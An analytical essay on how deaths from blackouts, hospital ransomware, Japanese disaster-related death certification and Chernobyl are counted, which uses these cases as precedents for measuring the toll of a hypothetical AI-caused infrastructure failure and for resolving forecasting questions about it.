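A power cut or a hospital cyberattack harms people mostly through the services it stops, whereas heat in a care home harms residents directly. An AI system that disabled an electricity grid or a hospital's computers would kill mainly by stopping services, so these events are the nearest precedent for counting its victims. They tend to kill tens or hundreds of people, so ordinary variation in deaths can hide the toll.

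### The Texas freeze of February 2021

A storm in February 2021 brought days of freezing weather to Texas, the power grid collapsed, and millions lost electricity or clean water. The state's final toll was 246 deaths. According to The Texas Tribune (2022), the count covered 11 February to 4 June 2021, so it could include people who died of their injuries months later and bodies that workers found while repairing damaged homes.

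This was a fairly active named-case count. State epidemiologists used forms on which certifiers mark a death as disaster-related, along with notices from certifiers, and also read through death certificates for cases nobody had reported (The Texas Tribune, 2021). According to Insurance Journal (2022), 161 of the 246 died of cold, and 125 of those were 60 or older. Dangerous roads killed 22 people, carbon monoxide 19, fires 10 and falls 9. The remaining 25 had an existing illness that got worse, for example because they missed dialysis or ran out of oxygen.

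That last group looks too small, because cold, like heat, often kills people who are already ill, and their death certificates may not mention the cold. One man in Abilene reportedly froze to death in his reclining chair. A medical examiner can recognise a death like that, but is much more likely to miss the part cold played in a heart attack in the same room.

A year after the storm, Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who had advised BuzzFeed News on an earlier and lower estimate, put the toll at 814. COVID-19 was already killing many Texans, so he could not simply compare deaths with a normal February. KUT (2022) reports that he separated the state's excess deaths from its COVID-19 deaths. In the weeks before the storm the two had moved "in tandem", so COVID-19 seemed to explain nearly all of the excess. During the storm, excess deaths rose above COVID-19 deaths, and he attributed the difference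 to the storm.

The method depends on doctors recording COVID-19 deaths as reliably during the storm as before it. Suppose 5,800 people died when 4,000 would have been normal, and doctors attributed 1,000 of the deaths to COVID-19. The storm's toll is then 800. If closed test sites and overloaded hospitals led doctors to miss another 100 COVID-19 deaths, the real toll is 700. Karlinsky called his own figure "very, very preliminary", which seems right. Even if it is too high by a third, the toll is more than twice the state's.

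Neither number is the death toll of the power failure. Most of the 22 people who died on the roads would presumably have crashed even if the power had stayed on. If an AI system had caused the grid to collapse during that storm, the right baseline would have been an equally cold February with a working grid. The records contain no such February, so a researcher would have to estimate its deaths from a curve relating cold to mortality and subtract them from the actual deaths.

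### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal is a cleaner case because it came in mild weather. Power failed across the mainland of both countries at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 and stayed off for about ten hours.

Reports attributed few individual deaths to the 2025 Iberian blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, give seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal, four of them from carbon monoxide or fire. They call the Spanish deaths confirmed, but they cite a news article from the day after the blackout, when, according to its headline, the deaths were under investigation. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, cite a 30 April press report of ten deaths.

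Both teams also estimated excess deaths, but they used different baselines. García-García and colleagues used Spain's daily monitoring system, which collects death notices from 4,128 civil registries covering 94% of the population and projects expected deaths for each day. Konstantinoudis and Riou fitted a model to daily deaths from 2010 to 27 April 2025, accounting for public holidays, season, long-term trend and temperature over the previous three weeks. They excluded only the weeks when COVID-19 killed more than 100 people in either country.

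| Country | Estimate | Period (2025) | Excess deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | García-García and colleagues | 28–30 April | 147 | −35 to 330 |
| Spain | Konstantinoudis and Riou | 28 April | 14 | −59 to 80 |
| Spain | Konstantinoudis and Riou | 28–30 April | 167 | 28 to 300 |
| Spain | Konstantinoudis and Riou | 28 April–4 May | 72 | −202 to 319 |
| Portugal | Konstantinoudis and Riou | 28–30 April | 6 | −65 to 73 |
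| Portugal | Konstantinoudis and Riou | 28 April–4 May | −19 | −154 to 94 |

Konstantinoudis and Riou criticise the Spanish team for not reporting any test of its model and for leaving the COVID-19 years out of its data. They tested their own model by predicting each week of 2025 before the blackout from the weeks that preceded it. Yet the two central estimates for 28–30 April are only 20 deaths apart. (Konstantinoudis and Riou describe their 167 as a 2.4% increase. That seems to be a slip, because Spain would normally have about 3,480 deaths in three days, which makes it 4.8%.)

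The teams disagree on whether the excess could be chance, mostly because they treat uncertainty differently. García-García and colleagues estimated 20 fewer deaths than expected on the day of the blackout, 84 more the next day and 83 more the day after, each with a margin of about 60 either way. The limits of their three-day interval match the sums of the daily limits almost exactly, but adding the limits is correct only if the model's errors all go in the same direction. If the errors on the three days were unrelated, they would partly cancel. The margin would then be about 105 instead of 182, and the interval would run from 42 to 252, well above zero.

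Their own data suggest that the wider interval is closer to the truth. They calculated the same three-day figure for 162 days in the spring of six years, and the blackout's ranked twelfth. So Spain has an excess of 147 or more in roughly one three-day span in fifteen without a blackout, whereas the narrower interval implies about one in 300. Neighbouring spans share days, so one period of high mortality can account for several of the spans ranked above the blackout.

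By the end of the week the estimated excess had shrunk to 72 deaths, with an interval far too wide to exclude zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that mortality displacement or the extra noise in a longer period could explain the drop, and the data fit both explanations. The two teams also disagree about the ages of those who died. García-García and colleagues estimate that 94 of their 147 excess deaths were among people aged 65 to 84, while Konstantinoudis and Riou estimate that 99 of their 167 were among people aged 85 and over.

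If an AI malfunction had caused this blackout, a forecasting question might have asked whether it killed at least 100 people. The answer would clearly be No based on the named cases and probably Yes based on the three-day excess estimate. If the uncertainty in Konstantinoudis and Riou's figures is roughly bell-shaped, the chance that the true excess was over 100 is about 83% for the three days and about 42% for the week, so a resolver's choice between the two periods would in effect decide the answer.

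Earlier blackouts are only a rough guide to how many people Spain's blackout killed. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite studies that found 2% to 6% more deaths after smaller outages in New York and 11% more in the three days after a typhoon cut the power in the Tokyo area. In Spain, a 2% rise over three days would mean about 70 extra deaths, and an 11% rise about 380. Researchers can estimate well how deaths rise with heat because every summer provides more hot days, but large blackouts are rare and differ in length, weather and the number of people who depend on electrical equipment.

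The blackout also cut off the system meant to measure its effects. Registries stopped sending death notices for a few days and then sent them all together. García-García and colleagues say this did not affect the final counts, but anyone who looked at the figures that week would have seen an apparent fall in deaths. If an AI system took down communications for a month, officials would have to count the dead without much of the data they normally use.

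### Ransomware and patients already in hospital

A cyberattack on one hospital kills too few people to show up in any national death toll. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its computers until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) measured how ransomware attacks affect patients by comparing attacked hospitals with unattacked ones, before and during each attack.

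The earlier working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay lists 374 attacks on American healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021, of which 74 hit a total of 163 hospitals. The researchers linked the attacks to records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In the first week of an attack, the affected hospitals' patient volume fell by 17% to 25%, and they received 26% fewer emergency patients by ambulance.

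Because of those diversions, the patients who still arrive during an attack may be healthier or sicker than usual. The researchers therefore focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack was discovered, since neither those patients nor their doctors could have planned for it.

The natural comparison is with people admitted in the five weeks before the attack who had already left or died by the time it began. But these groups would have different death rates even without an attack. Someone who stays for 20 days is much more likely to be in hospital on any given date than someone who stays for two, and long stays mean serious illness. To remove this difference, the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals in the same state, but in a different hospital region, that had not been hit:

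effect of the attack = gap between the two groups at attacked hospitals − gap between the two groups at unattacked hospitals

Economists call this difference-in-differences. In the simplest version, patients present at the unattacked hospitals on the date of the attack were 2.77 percentage points more likely to die in hospital than the earlier patients. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was 3.95 points, so the estimated effect of the attack is the extra 1.18 points.

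Adjusting for age, existing illnesses, intensive care and similar factors raises the estimate to 1.27 percentage points, according to the appendix by Neprash and colleagues. The standard error is 0.44, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.1. Using hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison group gives 1.40 points. About 3.7% of all patients in the study died in hospital, so these effects are relative increases of 34% to 38%, the range given in the paper's abstract.

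### About one death per attack

According to the cybersecurity company Paubox, the researchers estimated in an earlier version of the paper that the attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The working paper's two estimated effects on the death rate were 0.77 and 1.2 percentage points, so those tolls imply that about 5,500 patients were in hospital when an attack began. If that number is right, the larger effects in the published paper would raise the toll to 70 to 77, or about one death per attack.

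A toll this small would not show up in national statistics. About 3 million people die in the United States each year, or nearly 60,000 a week, so a 2% change in a normal week is more than 1,000 deaths. The hospitals could not have noticed it either. The 5,500 patients were spread over 163 hospitals, or about 34 each. Two of those 34 would normally die, and an attack raises that to about 2.4.

The study can find the effect because it leaves out almost everyone who was not exposed, and with them nearly all of the unrelated deaths that would otherwise hide it. At a death rate of about 6%, we would expect roughly 330 deaths among 5,500 patients this sick, give or take about 36 by chance. An extra 70 deaths is about twice that margin.

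Such a study needs a list of who was exposed and when, records of what happened to individual patients, and a similar group that was not exposed. The Iberian blackout left no such group, because nearly everyone on the Spanish mainland lost power at the same moment. An AI failure could be studied this way if it hit a few dozen hospitals at different times, but not if it hit every hospital in the country on the same afternoon.

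### Doubts about the hospital estimate

The most serious doubt comes from the working paper, in which McGlave and colleagues found that deaths in hospital rose but found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. The attacks may only have brought forward the deaths of patients who would have died within the month. Alternatively, staff without working computers may have taken longer to discharge dying patients, so that some died on the ward instead of at home or in a hospice. In that case the attacks would have changed where some people died, and the true toll would be smaller. It could also be that 30-day deaths did rise, but by too little to show, since many more patients die within 30 days than during their stay.

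The result also depends on the comparison group. In the working paper, which used all unattacked hospitals in the same state outside the attacked region, the effect was 0.77 points and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The published paper used hospitals that more closely resembled the attacked ones, and the effect rose to 1.27 points. Closer matching is a sensible change, but it probably accounts for most of the increase of nearly two-thirds. Without the two largest attacks, the published effect falls to 1.15 points and its interval just touches zero. With the other comparison group, the effect without those attacks is 1.26 points and its interval stays above zero.

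COVID-19 may also have biased the study's results. Most of the attacks came in 2020 and 2021, when waves of infection struck different regions of a state at different times and some criminal groups deliberately targeted healthcare. If they tended to attack hospitals that were about to be overwhelmed, the study's estimate of ransomware deaths would include some COVID-19 deaths. The researchers checked whether a hospital's death rate, patient numbers or revenue predicted an attack the following week, and none did. That makes this bias less likely, though a check on one earlier week is not very strong evidence about the week that followed.

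The toll is also too low because it leaves out younger patients, people with private Medicare plans and patients who arrived after the attack began. For patients admitted in the first week, McGlave and colleagues estimated that the death rate rose by about half a percentage point, but they warn that hospitals change which patients they accept during an attack. They found no rise in deaths among patients at neighbouring hospitals, which took in most of the diverted emergencies. AlgeriaTech's *The Line Has Been Crossed* cites a 2024 study of cardiac arrests at hospitals near a healthcare group attacked in May 2021 as evidence of harm at neighbouring hospitals. Cardiac arrests are a small share of admissions, so both findings could be right.

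The data include few small rural hospitals. Federally designated "critical access" hospitals, most of them small and remote, make up 7% of the attacked hospitals and 20% of the matched ones. Neprash is now leading a study of attacks on rural and safety-net hospitals, announced in July in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026). Patients may be in more danger than these averages suggest when their hospital goes offline and the next one is fifty miles away.

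### One patient in Düsseldorf and one in London

Courts and hospitals judge deaths one at a time, and they ask different questions from an epidemiologist.

On 11 September 2020, an ambulance was carrying a woman with an aortic aneurysm to Düsseldorf University Hospital, which ransomware had disabled. The crew had to take her to Wuppertal, 32 kilometres away, where she died shortly after arriving, according to CCDCOE's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*. Prosecutors in Cologne opened a negligent homicide investigation, and Fortune (2020) reported that hers might be the first recorded death linked to ransomware.

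To convict anyone, the prosecutors would have needed to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the attack had caused her death. They consulted doctors, ordered an autopsy and reconstructed the journey minute by minute. The prosecutor, Markus Hartmann, concluded that she was so ill when the ambulance collected her that she would have died at either hospital. "The delay was of no relevance to the final outcome", he told WIRED (quoted in Schneier on Security, *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death*, 2020). He thought the attack had made no difference, which is a stronger conclusion than a lack of proof. But many people still know the case as the first ransomware death, because the investigation was reported much more widely than its result.

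The London case reached the opposite result, but by a much lower standard. In June 2024, ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its patient safety investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack.

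An investigation of this kind is meant to help a hospital learn from what went wrong. It does not have to decide whether the patient would have lived if the result had come on time, or how much each factor mattered. The trust's statement is therefore evidence that the attack contributed to the death, but it leaves open whether the patient would have survived without it. The London patient counts if a question's rules accept an official finding that a cyberattack contributed to a death, but the published findings are not enough if the rules require that the death would not have happened without the attack.

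The same standards would exclude nearly every death in the Medicare estimate. If about 400 of the 5,500 patients died and about 70 of those deaths were extra, the attack caused at least one in six of the deaths. A civil court in England or the United States generally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and one in six is far below that. A judge who knew only that each patient had been in an attacked hospital would have to reject all 400 families' claims, even if the estimate of 70 extra deaths were exactly right.

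## Japan's disaster-related deaths: committees that decide case by case

In Japan, when somebody dies from the strain or disruption that follows a natural disaster, the municipality where they lived can certify a disaster-related death (*saigai kanrenshi*), usually on the advice of a panel of doctors and lawyers. Families' claims often succeed. A certified death is added to the official toll, and the family normally receives a condolence payment.

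A 1973 Japanese law offered up to 500,000 yen to relatives of a disaster victim, according to *Examining the Indirect Death Surveillance System of The Great East Japan Earthquake*, and since 1991 the maximum has been 5 million yen (roughly $30,000). The payments began to cover disaster-related deaths in January 1995, the month of the Kobe earthquake.

Not all of Japan's "related" deaths are indirect. The official definition covers illnesses brought on by the physical burden of evacuation and injuries from the disaster that later got worse. Victor Li (2026), in *The Kumamoto earthquake's unfinished tragedy*, describes the first death certified after the earthquake in Kumamoto, southern Japan, on 28 July 2026. A woman aged over 90 fell during the earthquake, bled around the brain and died within a month. Japan counts her death as related, although it was a direct death that was delayed.

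### From application to decision

Officials investigate whether the disaster played a part in a death only if a relative applies, according to Adnkronos' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026). The municipality passes the application to the panel, which can accept it, reject it or ask for more documents. The municipality then makes the formal decision. If it approves the application, it pays 5 million yen for a main earner and 2.5 million for anyone else.

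After an earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula, in Ishikawa Prefecture, on 1 January 2024, several towns that had no panel of their own shared the prefecture's five-member panel. By its first meeting, on 14 May, the families of more than 100 people had applied. The panel examined 35 deaths that day and accepted 30 as disaster-related (Arab News, 2024). The Japan News' *Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026), an editorial, says that before the earthquake only the city of Kanazawa had rules for setting up a panel, and that 60% of Japan's municipalities still lacked them in August 2025.

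The panel publishes short reasons for its decisions. In its notice of the 29th session (2025), Ishikawa Prefecture cited repeated moves after the earthquake and weakness caused by losing power and water in a care home as grounds for acceptance. The usual ground for rejection is that an existing illness caused the death. As with heat deaths, the medical file often cannot show whether an 88-year-old with heart failure would have died that month anyway.

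A family whose claim is rejected can ask for another review or sue the municipality. The Noto panel reviewed one rejected case in March 2026, one in early June and one in late June, and rejected all three again.

### Certified deaths after three earthquakes

| Event | Direct deaths | Certified related deaths | Date of the related count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 earthquake and tsunami, all Japan | About 15,900, plus about 2,500 missing | 3,810 | 31 December 2025 |
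| 2011, Fukushima Prefecture only | About 1,600 | 2,350 | 31 December 2025 |
| 2016 Kumamoto earthquake | 50 | 228 | March 2026 |
| 2024 Noto earthquake | 228 | 520 | 28 July 2026 |

The direct deaths for 2011 are rounded police figures. The related deaths come from the Reconstruction Agency's *Number of earthquake-related deaths in the Great East Japan Earthquake* (2026). Fukushima accounts for 62% of the related deaths because the nuclear accident there forced a long evacuation, in which hospital patients and care-home residents were moved, often more than once. These deaths came mainly from the upheaval rather than from radiation, whose victims are much harder to count. Across Japan, 88% of the people whose deaths were certified as related were over 65.

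Municipalities keep certifying deaths for years after a disaster. Fukushima added two in 2025, more than thirteen years after the tsunami, though the deaths may have happened much earlier, since a family can apply years afterwards. For the 2016 earthquake, Li reports 228 related deaths, more than four times the direct toll.

The count of related deaths from the Noto earthquake grew steadily. *Disaster-related deaths* (Yamamura, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives 15 by 5 February 2024, and Nippon.com's *One year since the Noto Peninsula earthquake* gives 261 by 24 December 2024. The count reached 417 by July 2025 and 520 by July 2026, while direct deaths stayed at 228 from December 2024 onwards. On 27 November 2026, almost three years after the earthquake, officials certified three more related deaths, which brought the combined toll to 761, according to Cedar News (2026), citing the broadcaster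 NHK.

If a forecasting question had asked whether the Noto earthquake would kill 500 people by the end of 2024, the resolver would probably have declared No. A week before that date, the toll was 489, and about 200 applications were undecided in Ishikawa. But many more than 500 of the people now certified had already died.

The toll also depends slightly on the area counted. In August 2026 Ishikawa Prefecture put the toll at 736, excluding 14 related deaths in neighbouring Toyama and Niigata prefectures. Its count for the whole earthquake includes them.

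### Would another panel decide the same way?

Each municipality sets up its own committee, and there are no unified national guidelines for certification, according to *Indirect Disaster-Related Deaths Among Hemodialysis Patients*, which studied 520 certified deaths in Minamisoma, a city near the Fukushima plant. PreventionWeb's *Japan: Gov't balks at setting standards* describes a survey by the newspaper Mainichi Shimbun in which 28 of 37 local governments wanted national criteria. The national government refused because new criteria "could clash with the certifications being issued by local governments". That is a fair worry for families who already have a decision, but it also implies that the local decisions might not fit one standard.

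The closest thing to a shared standard is an informal rule that the city of Nagaoka adopted after an earthquake in 2004. Under this rule, deaths within a week of the disaster are presumed related to it, deaths within a month are considered probably related, and deaths after six months are presumed unrelated. In 2011 the health ministry sent the rule to other municipalities as an example. A time limit helps panels treat similar cases alike, but six months is too short for Fukushima, where people lived as evacuees for years. Courts have not treated the limit as binding. In 2015 the Morioka District Court overturned the city of Rikuzentakata's refusal to certify a man's death from a heart attack, about nine months after the tsunami, as disaster-related.

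Even one panel's acceptance rate can change a great deal. Ishikawa's notices give running totals for the joint panel, and subtracting each total from the next gives the number of cases it accepted in each period.

| Period | Accepted | Rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to 29 July 2025 | 403 | 126 | 76% |
| To 17 March 2026 | 79 | 127 | 38% |
| To 9 June 2026 | 18 | 57 | 24% |
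| To 28 July 2026 | 5 | 34 | 13% |

At its 53rd session, on 28 July 2026, the panel rejected all 15 cases. The most likely explanation is that families with strong cases applied first. In a Cabinet Office summary of 286 accepted Noto deaths, 66% occurred within three months of the earthquake, when a link to the disaster is easiest to argue. But the figures would look the same if the panel had become stricter. To tell which explanation is right, somebody would have to give old files to new panel members and compare their decisions with the original ones.

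Differences between towns are harder to interpret. In the four 2026 sessions mentioned above, the panel accepted 4 of 13 cases from Nanao, 2 of 16 from Wajima and none of 11 from Suzu. The same panel judged all of these cases, and with numbers this small, chance could explain the differences. Towns were even harder to compare after the 2011 earthquake because procedures also differed from place to place, as Sadaike, Kikuchi and Gerster describe.

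### What the payment does to the count

The payment gives families a reason to report deaths that a doctor would never have linked to the disaster. It also makes the count depend on who applies, which Zaima, a former panel member quoted by Adnkronos, criticises. Someone who lived alone and had no close relatives can die in a cold house without anybody filing a claim, and such people are among the most likely to die.

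*Analysis of Disaster-Related Deaths in the Great East Japan Earthquake*, a study of the city of Ishinomaki, warns that the payment may also lead panels to recognize too many deaths, perhaps because members find it hard to refuse a grieving family. But families can have other reasons to apply. In one of the three Noto deaths certified in November 2026, the family had no right to the payment.

*Examining the Indirect Death Surveillance System* used excess deaths to estimate how many indirect deaths the 2011 earthquake caused. It compared 651,442 observed deaths between 2010 and 2019 with 624,695 expected ones, an excess of 26,747. Subtracting 19,759 direct deaths gives 6,988 indirect deaths, about 3,204 more than municipalities had certified. By that estimate, municipalities certified just over half of the indirect deaths.

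I doubt the figure of 3,204 for two reasons. First, the 19,759 seems to include the certified related deaths, since the police count of about 15,900 plus roughly 3,800 related deaths comes to almost the same number. If so, the calculation subtracted them twice, and the number missed could be nearly 7,000, less any missing people whose families had registered them as dead. Second, a 1% error in the baseline comes to about 6,200 deaths over ten years, enough to erase the shortfall or double it. An undercount still seems more likely than an overcount, because nobody looks for related deaths unless someone applies, but this calculation is weak evidence of its size.

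### Death certificates in the United States and coroners in British Columbia

In the United States, the doctor, medical examiner or coroner who certifies a death decides whether a disaster belongs on the certificate, without waiting for the family to apply. Under guidance that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, issued in October 2017, a death counts as indirect if unsafe conditions or the loss of usual services contributed to it. The guidance also covers the time before the disaster arrives, so a man who dies falling off a ladder while boarding up his windows would count.

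This standard is broader than Japan's and also applies to disasters that people cause. Japan's *Act on Provision of Disaster Condolence Grant* (1973) covers only damage from storms, earthquakes and "other abnormal natural phenomena". Deaths in the Fukushima evacuation qualify because an earthquake and tsunami caused the nuclear accident. If an AI system shut down a city's electricity without a natural disaster, the law would not cover the victims. Japan would have to create a new scheme before its panels could count them.

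Puerto Rico's count of 64 showed the weakness of the American approach, which relies on the certifying doctor to link a death to the disaster.

British Columbia's coroners did much better in a heatwave. In late June 2021 a heat dome, a mass of hot air trapped by high pressure, settled over western Canada. The coroners must investigate sudden and unexpected deaths whether or not a relative asks, and they could consider body and home temperatures as well as medical history. They attributed 619 deaths between 25 June and 1 July to the heat, and a review panel published its findings a year later. The province's disease-control centre estimated about 740 excess deaths for roughly the same week, so the coroners' count was about 84% of that estimate.

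More than half of those 619 people lived alone, and nearly all died indoors. A system based on family applications could easily miss such victims. But the coroners' task was made easier because they knew what they were looking for and had to cover only a single week. They would have found it harder to trace deaths spread over the following year, when they could no longer measure the heat in the victims' rooms.

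### What a panel for a forecasting question could copy

Written criteria are the easiest part of Japan's system to copy. The Cabinet Office's casebook of Noto decisions (2026) prints accepted and rejected cases side by side, along with Minamisoma's own criteria, so a new panel could see how earlier members decided borderline cases. The test of causation is the most important thing to write down, because a case like the London ransomware death can pass one test and fail another. AI questions that use words such as "caused" or "responsible for" don't specify which test applies.

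Access to records is harder, because a forecasting site has no right to see medical files. It would have to adopt the decisions of a public panel or pay for a study with legal access. Either way, the panel should avoid relying on applications, and could draw a random sample from all deaths in the affected area. Suppose 20,000 people died there in the year after an AI failure, and the panel judged that the failure caused 60 of the 500 deaths in its sample. Applying that 12% share to all 20,000 deaths gives an estimate of 2,400, with an interval of about 1,830 to 2,970 from sampling alone.

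Sampling would also keep the work manageable. The Noto panel reviewed 850 cases in 53 sessions over 26 months. The Japanese government estimates that an earthquake along the Nankai Trough, off the country's Pacific coast, could lead to as many as 50,000 related deaths. At Noto's overall acceptance rate of 59%, panels would have to review about 84,000 cases to certify that many. One panel working at Noto's speed would need more than 200 years to do that, but could review a sample of 500 in about 15 months.

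A question also needs two deadlines, one for the deaths and one for the decisions. It might count deaths within a year of the event and accept decisions made up to two years after that. The resolver should not assume that a panel will accept pending cases at the same rate as earlier ones. By July 2025 the Noto panel had accepted 76% of its cases. At that rate it would have accepted about 244 of the next 320, but it accepted 102.

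The Noto re-reviews suggest that an appeal to the same panel may not change much, though there were only three cases. A forecasting site could send disputed files, along with some undisputed ones, to different reviewers who have not seen the first decisions. If the second group disagreed with the first on one death in five, the resolver would know that a toll of 1,050 was too uncertain to settle a question about 1,000 deaths.

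## Chernobyl: delayed deaths too few to see in the statistics

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across much of Europe. Nearly all the deaths that researchers expect from the fallout are from cancers that take years or decades to develop. A panel reviewing an earthquake death can look for an evacuation, a cold room or a missed treatment, but it would find no such clue in a cancer patient's file, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. The UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR) holds that scientists cannot tell whether the accident, natural radiation or something else caused a particular person's cancer, according to UNIS Vienna, a UN information office.

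A list of names can therefore cover only the first few dozen victims. The larger tolls are all calculations, and they run up to 985,000.

### From fewer than 50 deaths to 985,000

By mid-2005, doctors and officials had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to the radiation, according to WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), a joint UN news release. Almost all were rescue workers. A WHO expert told RFE/RL (2005) that about 30 people died soon after the accident and about 20 more over the next two years, although the release says that some died as late as 2004. Some of these deaths may not have been caused by radiation, because Nuclear Engineering International's *consequences for health* counts 47 emergency workers, including some who died of other causes in later years.

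The release announced the findings of the Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of eight UN bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Its headline number of up to 4,000 eventual deaths included the deaths of about 50 emergency workers, nine children's deaths from thyroid cancer, and some 3,940 deaths that researchers projected from radiation doses.

Other researchers projected deaths for larger populations. In 1996, Elisabeth Cardis and others estimated that about 9,000 people would die in the contaminated parts of the three countries. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2018), a briefing on a 2006 study, put the toll for most of Europe at 16,000. *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)* (Fairlie and Sumner, 2006), which a Green member of the European Parliament commissioned, estimated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide. The figure of 985,000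 comes from the Russian scientist Alexey Yablokov, who used a different method.

| Toll | Population | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | Mostly rescue workers | To mid-2005 | Named cases |
| Up to 4,000 | 600,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas | Their lifetimes | Almost all projected from dose |
| About 9,000 | The same people and those in other contaminated areas, 6 to 7.4 million in all | Their lifetimes | Projected from dose |
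| 16,000 (6,700–38,000) | 570 million people in 40 European countries | To 2065 | Projected from dose |
| 30,000–60,000 | The world | Deaths from doses received by 2056 | Projected from dose |
| 985,000 | The world | April 1986 to the end of 2004 | Compared death rates, then extrapolated |

Fairlie and Sumner call the UN's use of the 4,000 figure manipulative at the least, because the table it came from gave 8,930 deaths for all the contaminated areas. Their complaint about the headline is fair, since the release opens with "a total of up to 4000 people" and explains only much further down that this covers the most exposed groups.

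### Dose times risk times people

A projection of this kind is an exposure–response model, like those for heatwaves, but its curve is a straight line. Researchers measure radiation dose in sieverts (Sv) or thousandths of a sievert (mSv). An average European receives about 1 mSv a year from natural sources. The projection is then

deaths = number of people × average dose in Sv × risk of fatal cancer per Sv

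The 600,000 people behind the 4,000 figure received 66 mSv each on average, according to Cardis and colleagues. With a risk of 10% per sievert, which is roughly what the published toll implies, the calculation is

600,000 × 0.066 × 0.10 = 3,960 deaths

Multiplying the first two numbers gives the collective dose, about 39,600 person-sieverts. The method relies on the linear no-threshold assumption, under which risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. If 100 mSv gives one person in 100 a fatal cancer, 1 mSv gives one person in 10,000 a fatal cancer. The number of deaths then depends only on the collective dose, so a thousand people with 100 mSv each and 100,000 people with 1 mSv each would both suffer ten deaths.

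The evidence for the straight line is much weaker at very low doses. Most of it comes from survivors of the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose risk of solid cancers appears to rise in a straight line between 0 and 150 mSv. Fairlie and Sumner also cite a study of nuclear workers with an average dose of 19.4 mSv, which found a small excess risk. At a few mSv or less, no study could enrol enough people to measure the effect, so researchers extend the line down to zero. One biological reason for doing so is that a single track of radiation through one cell may be enough to start a cancer.

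But the bomb survivors received their dose all at once, whereas people near Chernobyl received much of theirs over years. Beyea (2012) notes that until 2005 essentially no large study had directly shown a risk from exposure spread over time. Cells can repair some damage, so a slow dose may do less harm. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations guide national safety rules, therefore halves the risk found in the bomb survivors, to 5% per sievert. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences divided the survivors' risk by 1.5 instead.

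This choice alone produces the range in Fairlie and Sumner's estimate. They multiplied a worldwide collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts by 5% to get 30,000 deaths and by 10% to get 60,000. Fairlie's 2016 update multiplied a lower collective dose, 400,000 person-sieverts, by 10% to get 40,000 deaths (The Ecologist's *It's not over yet! 40,000 more cancer deaths predicted in Chernobyl aftermath*). Using 5% would have given 20,000.

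A lower risk per sievert also explains why the European estimate of 16,000 deaths is less than twice the 1996 estimate of 9,000. The 570 million Europeans received about 0.5 mSv each by 2005, or 285,000 person-sieverts in total, more than three times the collective dose used for the 1996 estimate. At a risk of 10% per sievert, that dose would cause about 28,500 deaths. The published 16,000 corresponds to a risk below 6% per sievert.

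### Why nobody can check the 4,000

The Chernobyl Forum expected perhaps 100,000 people in the most exposed groups to die of cancer even without the accident. Cardis and colleagues attribute 3.5% of all cancer deaths in those groups to radiation, which implies about 110,000 from other causes. WHO says about a quarter of people die of cancers unrelated to Chernobyl, which would be 150,000 of the 600,000 people in those groups. These estimates differ by up to 50,000, more than ten times the number of radiation deaths researchers would be trying to detect.

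An extra 4,000 cancer deaths would be hard to detect mainly because nobody knows the true baseline. Random variation in 110,000 deaths is only about 650 either way, so the extra deaths would stand out if the baseline were known. But small differences in smoking, drinking or diagnosis between the exposed group and a comparison group could easily change cancer deaths by 3% or 4%. Cardis and colleagues found that recorded cancers seemed to rise faster in the most contaminated regions, and they attribute this mainly to better diagnosis and registration.

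The baseline can also be too high. The clean-up workers were mostly healthy young adults, with an average age of 33. Yablokov cites official Russian figures in which their deaths were 78% to 88% of the number expected from general-population death rates, so subtracting expected deaths from actual deaths would suggest that the accident had saved lives.

Even a perfect baseline would not make the deaths detectable across Europe as a whole. If 16,000 deaths are 0.01% of the continent's cancer deaths, the total is around 160 million, and chance alone could raise or lower that by about 25,000.

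The delay also makes it hard to settle a question by a deadline. Cardis and colleagues estimate that the accident will cause 25,000 cancers other than thyroid cancer in Europe by 2065, but that only about 4,000 had appeared by 2006. If the same share of the projected 16,000 deaths had occurred by then, that would be about 2,500, but the number was probably lower because people die some time after diagnosis. Suppose someone had been asked in 1986 whether the accident would kill more than 1,000 people within 20 years. The answer would be No based on the named cases and probably Yes based on the model, and no death statistics could show which was right.

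### Why the thyroid cancers showed up

Thyroid cancer is the clear exception. According to WHO, the accident had caused about 4,000 cases by 2005, mainly in people who were children or adolescents in 1986. Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid, and children drank milk from cows that had grazed on contaminated grass. In the Gomel region of Belarus, young children's thyroids received 630 mSv on average, while the average whole-body dose in the most contaminated regions was about 10 mSv over 20 years.

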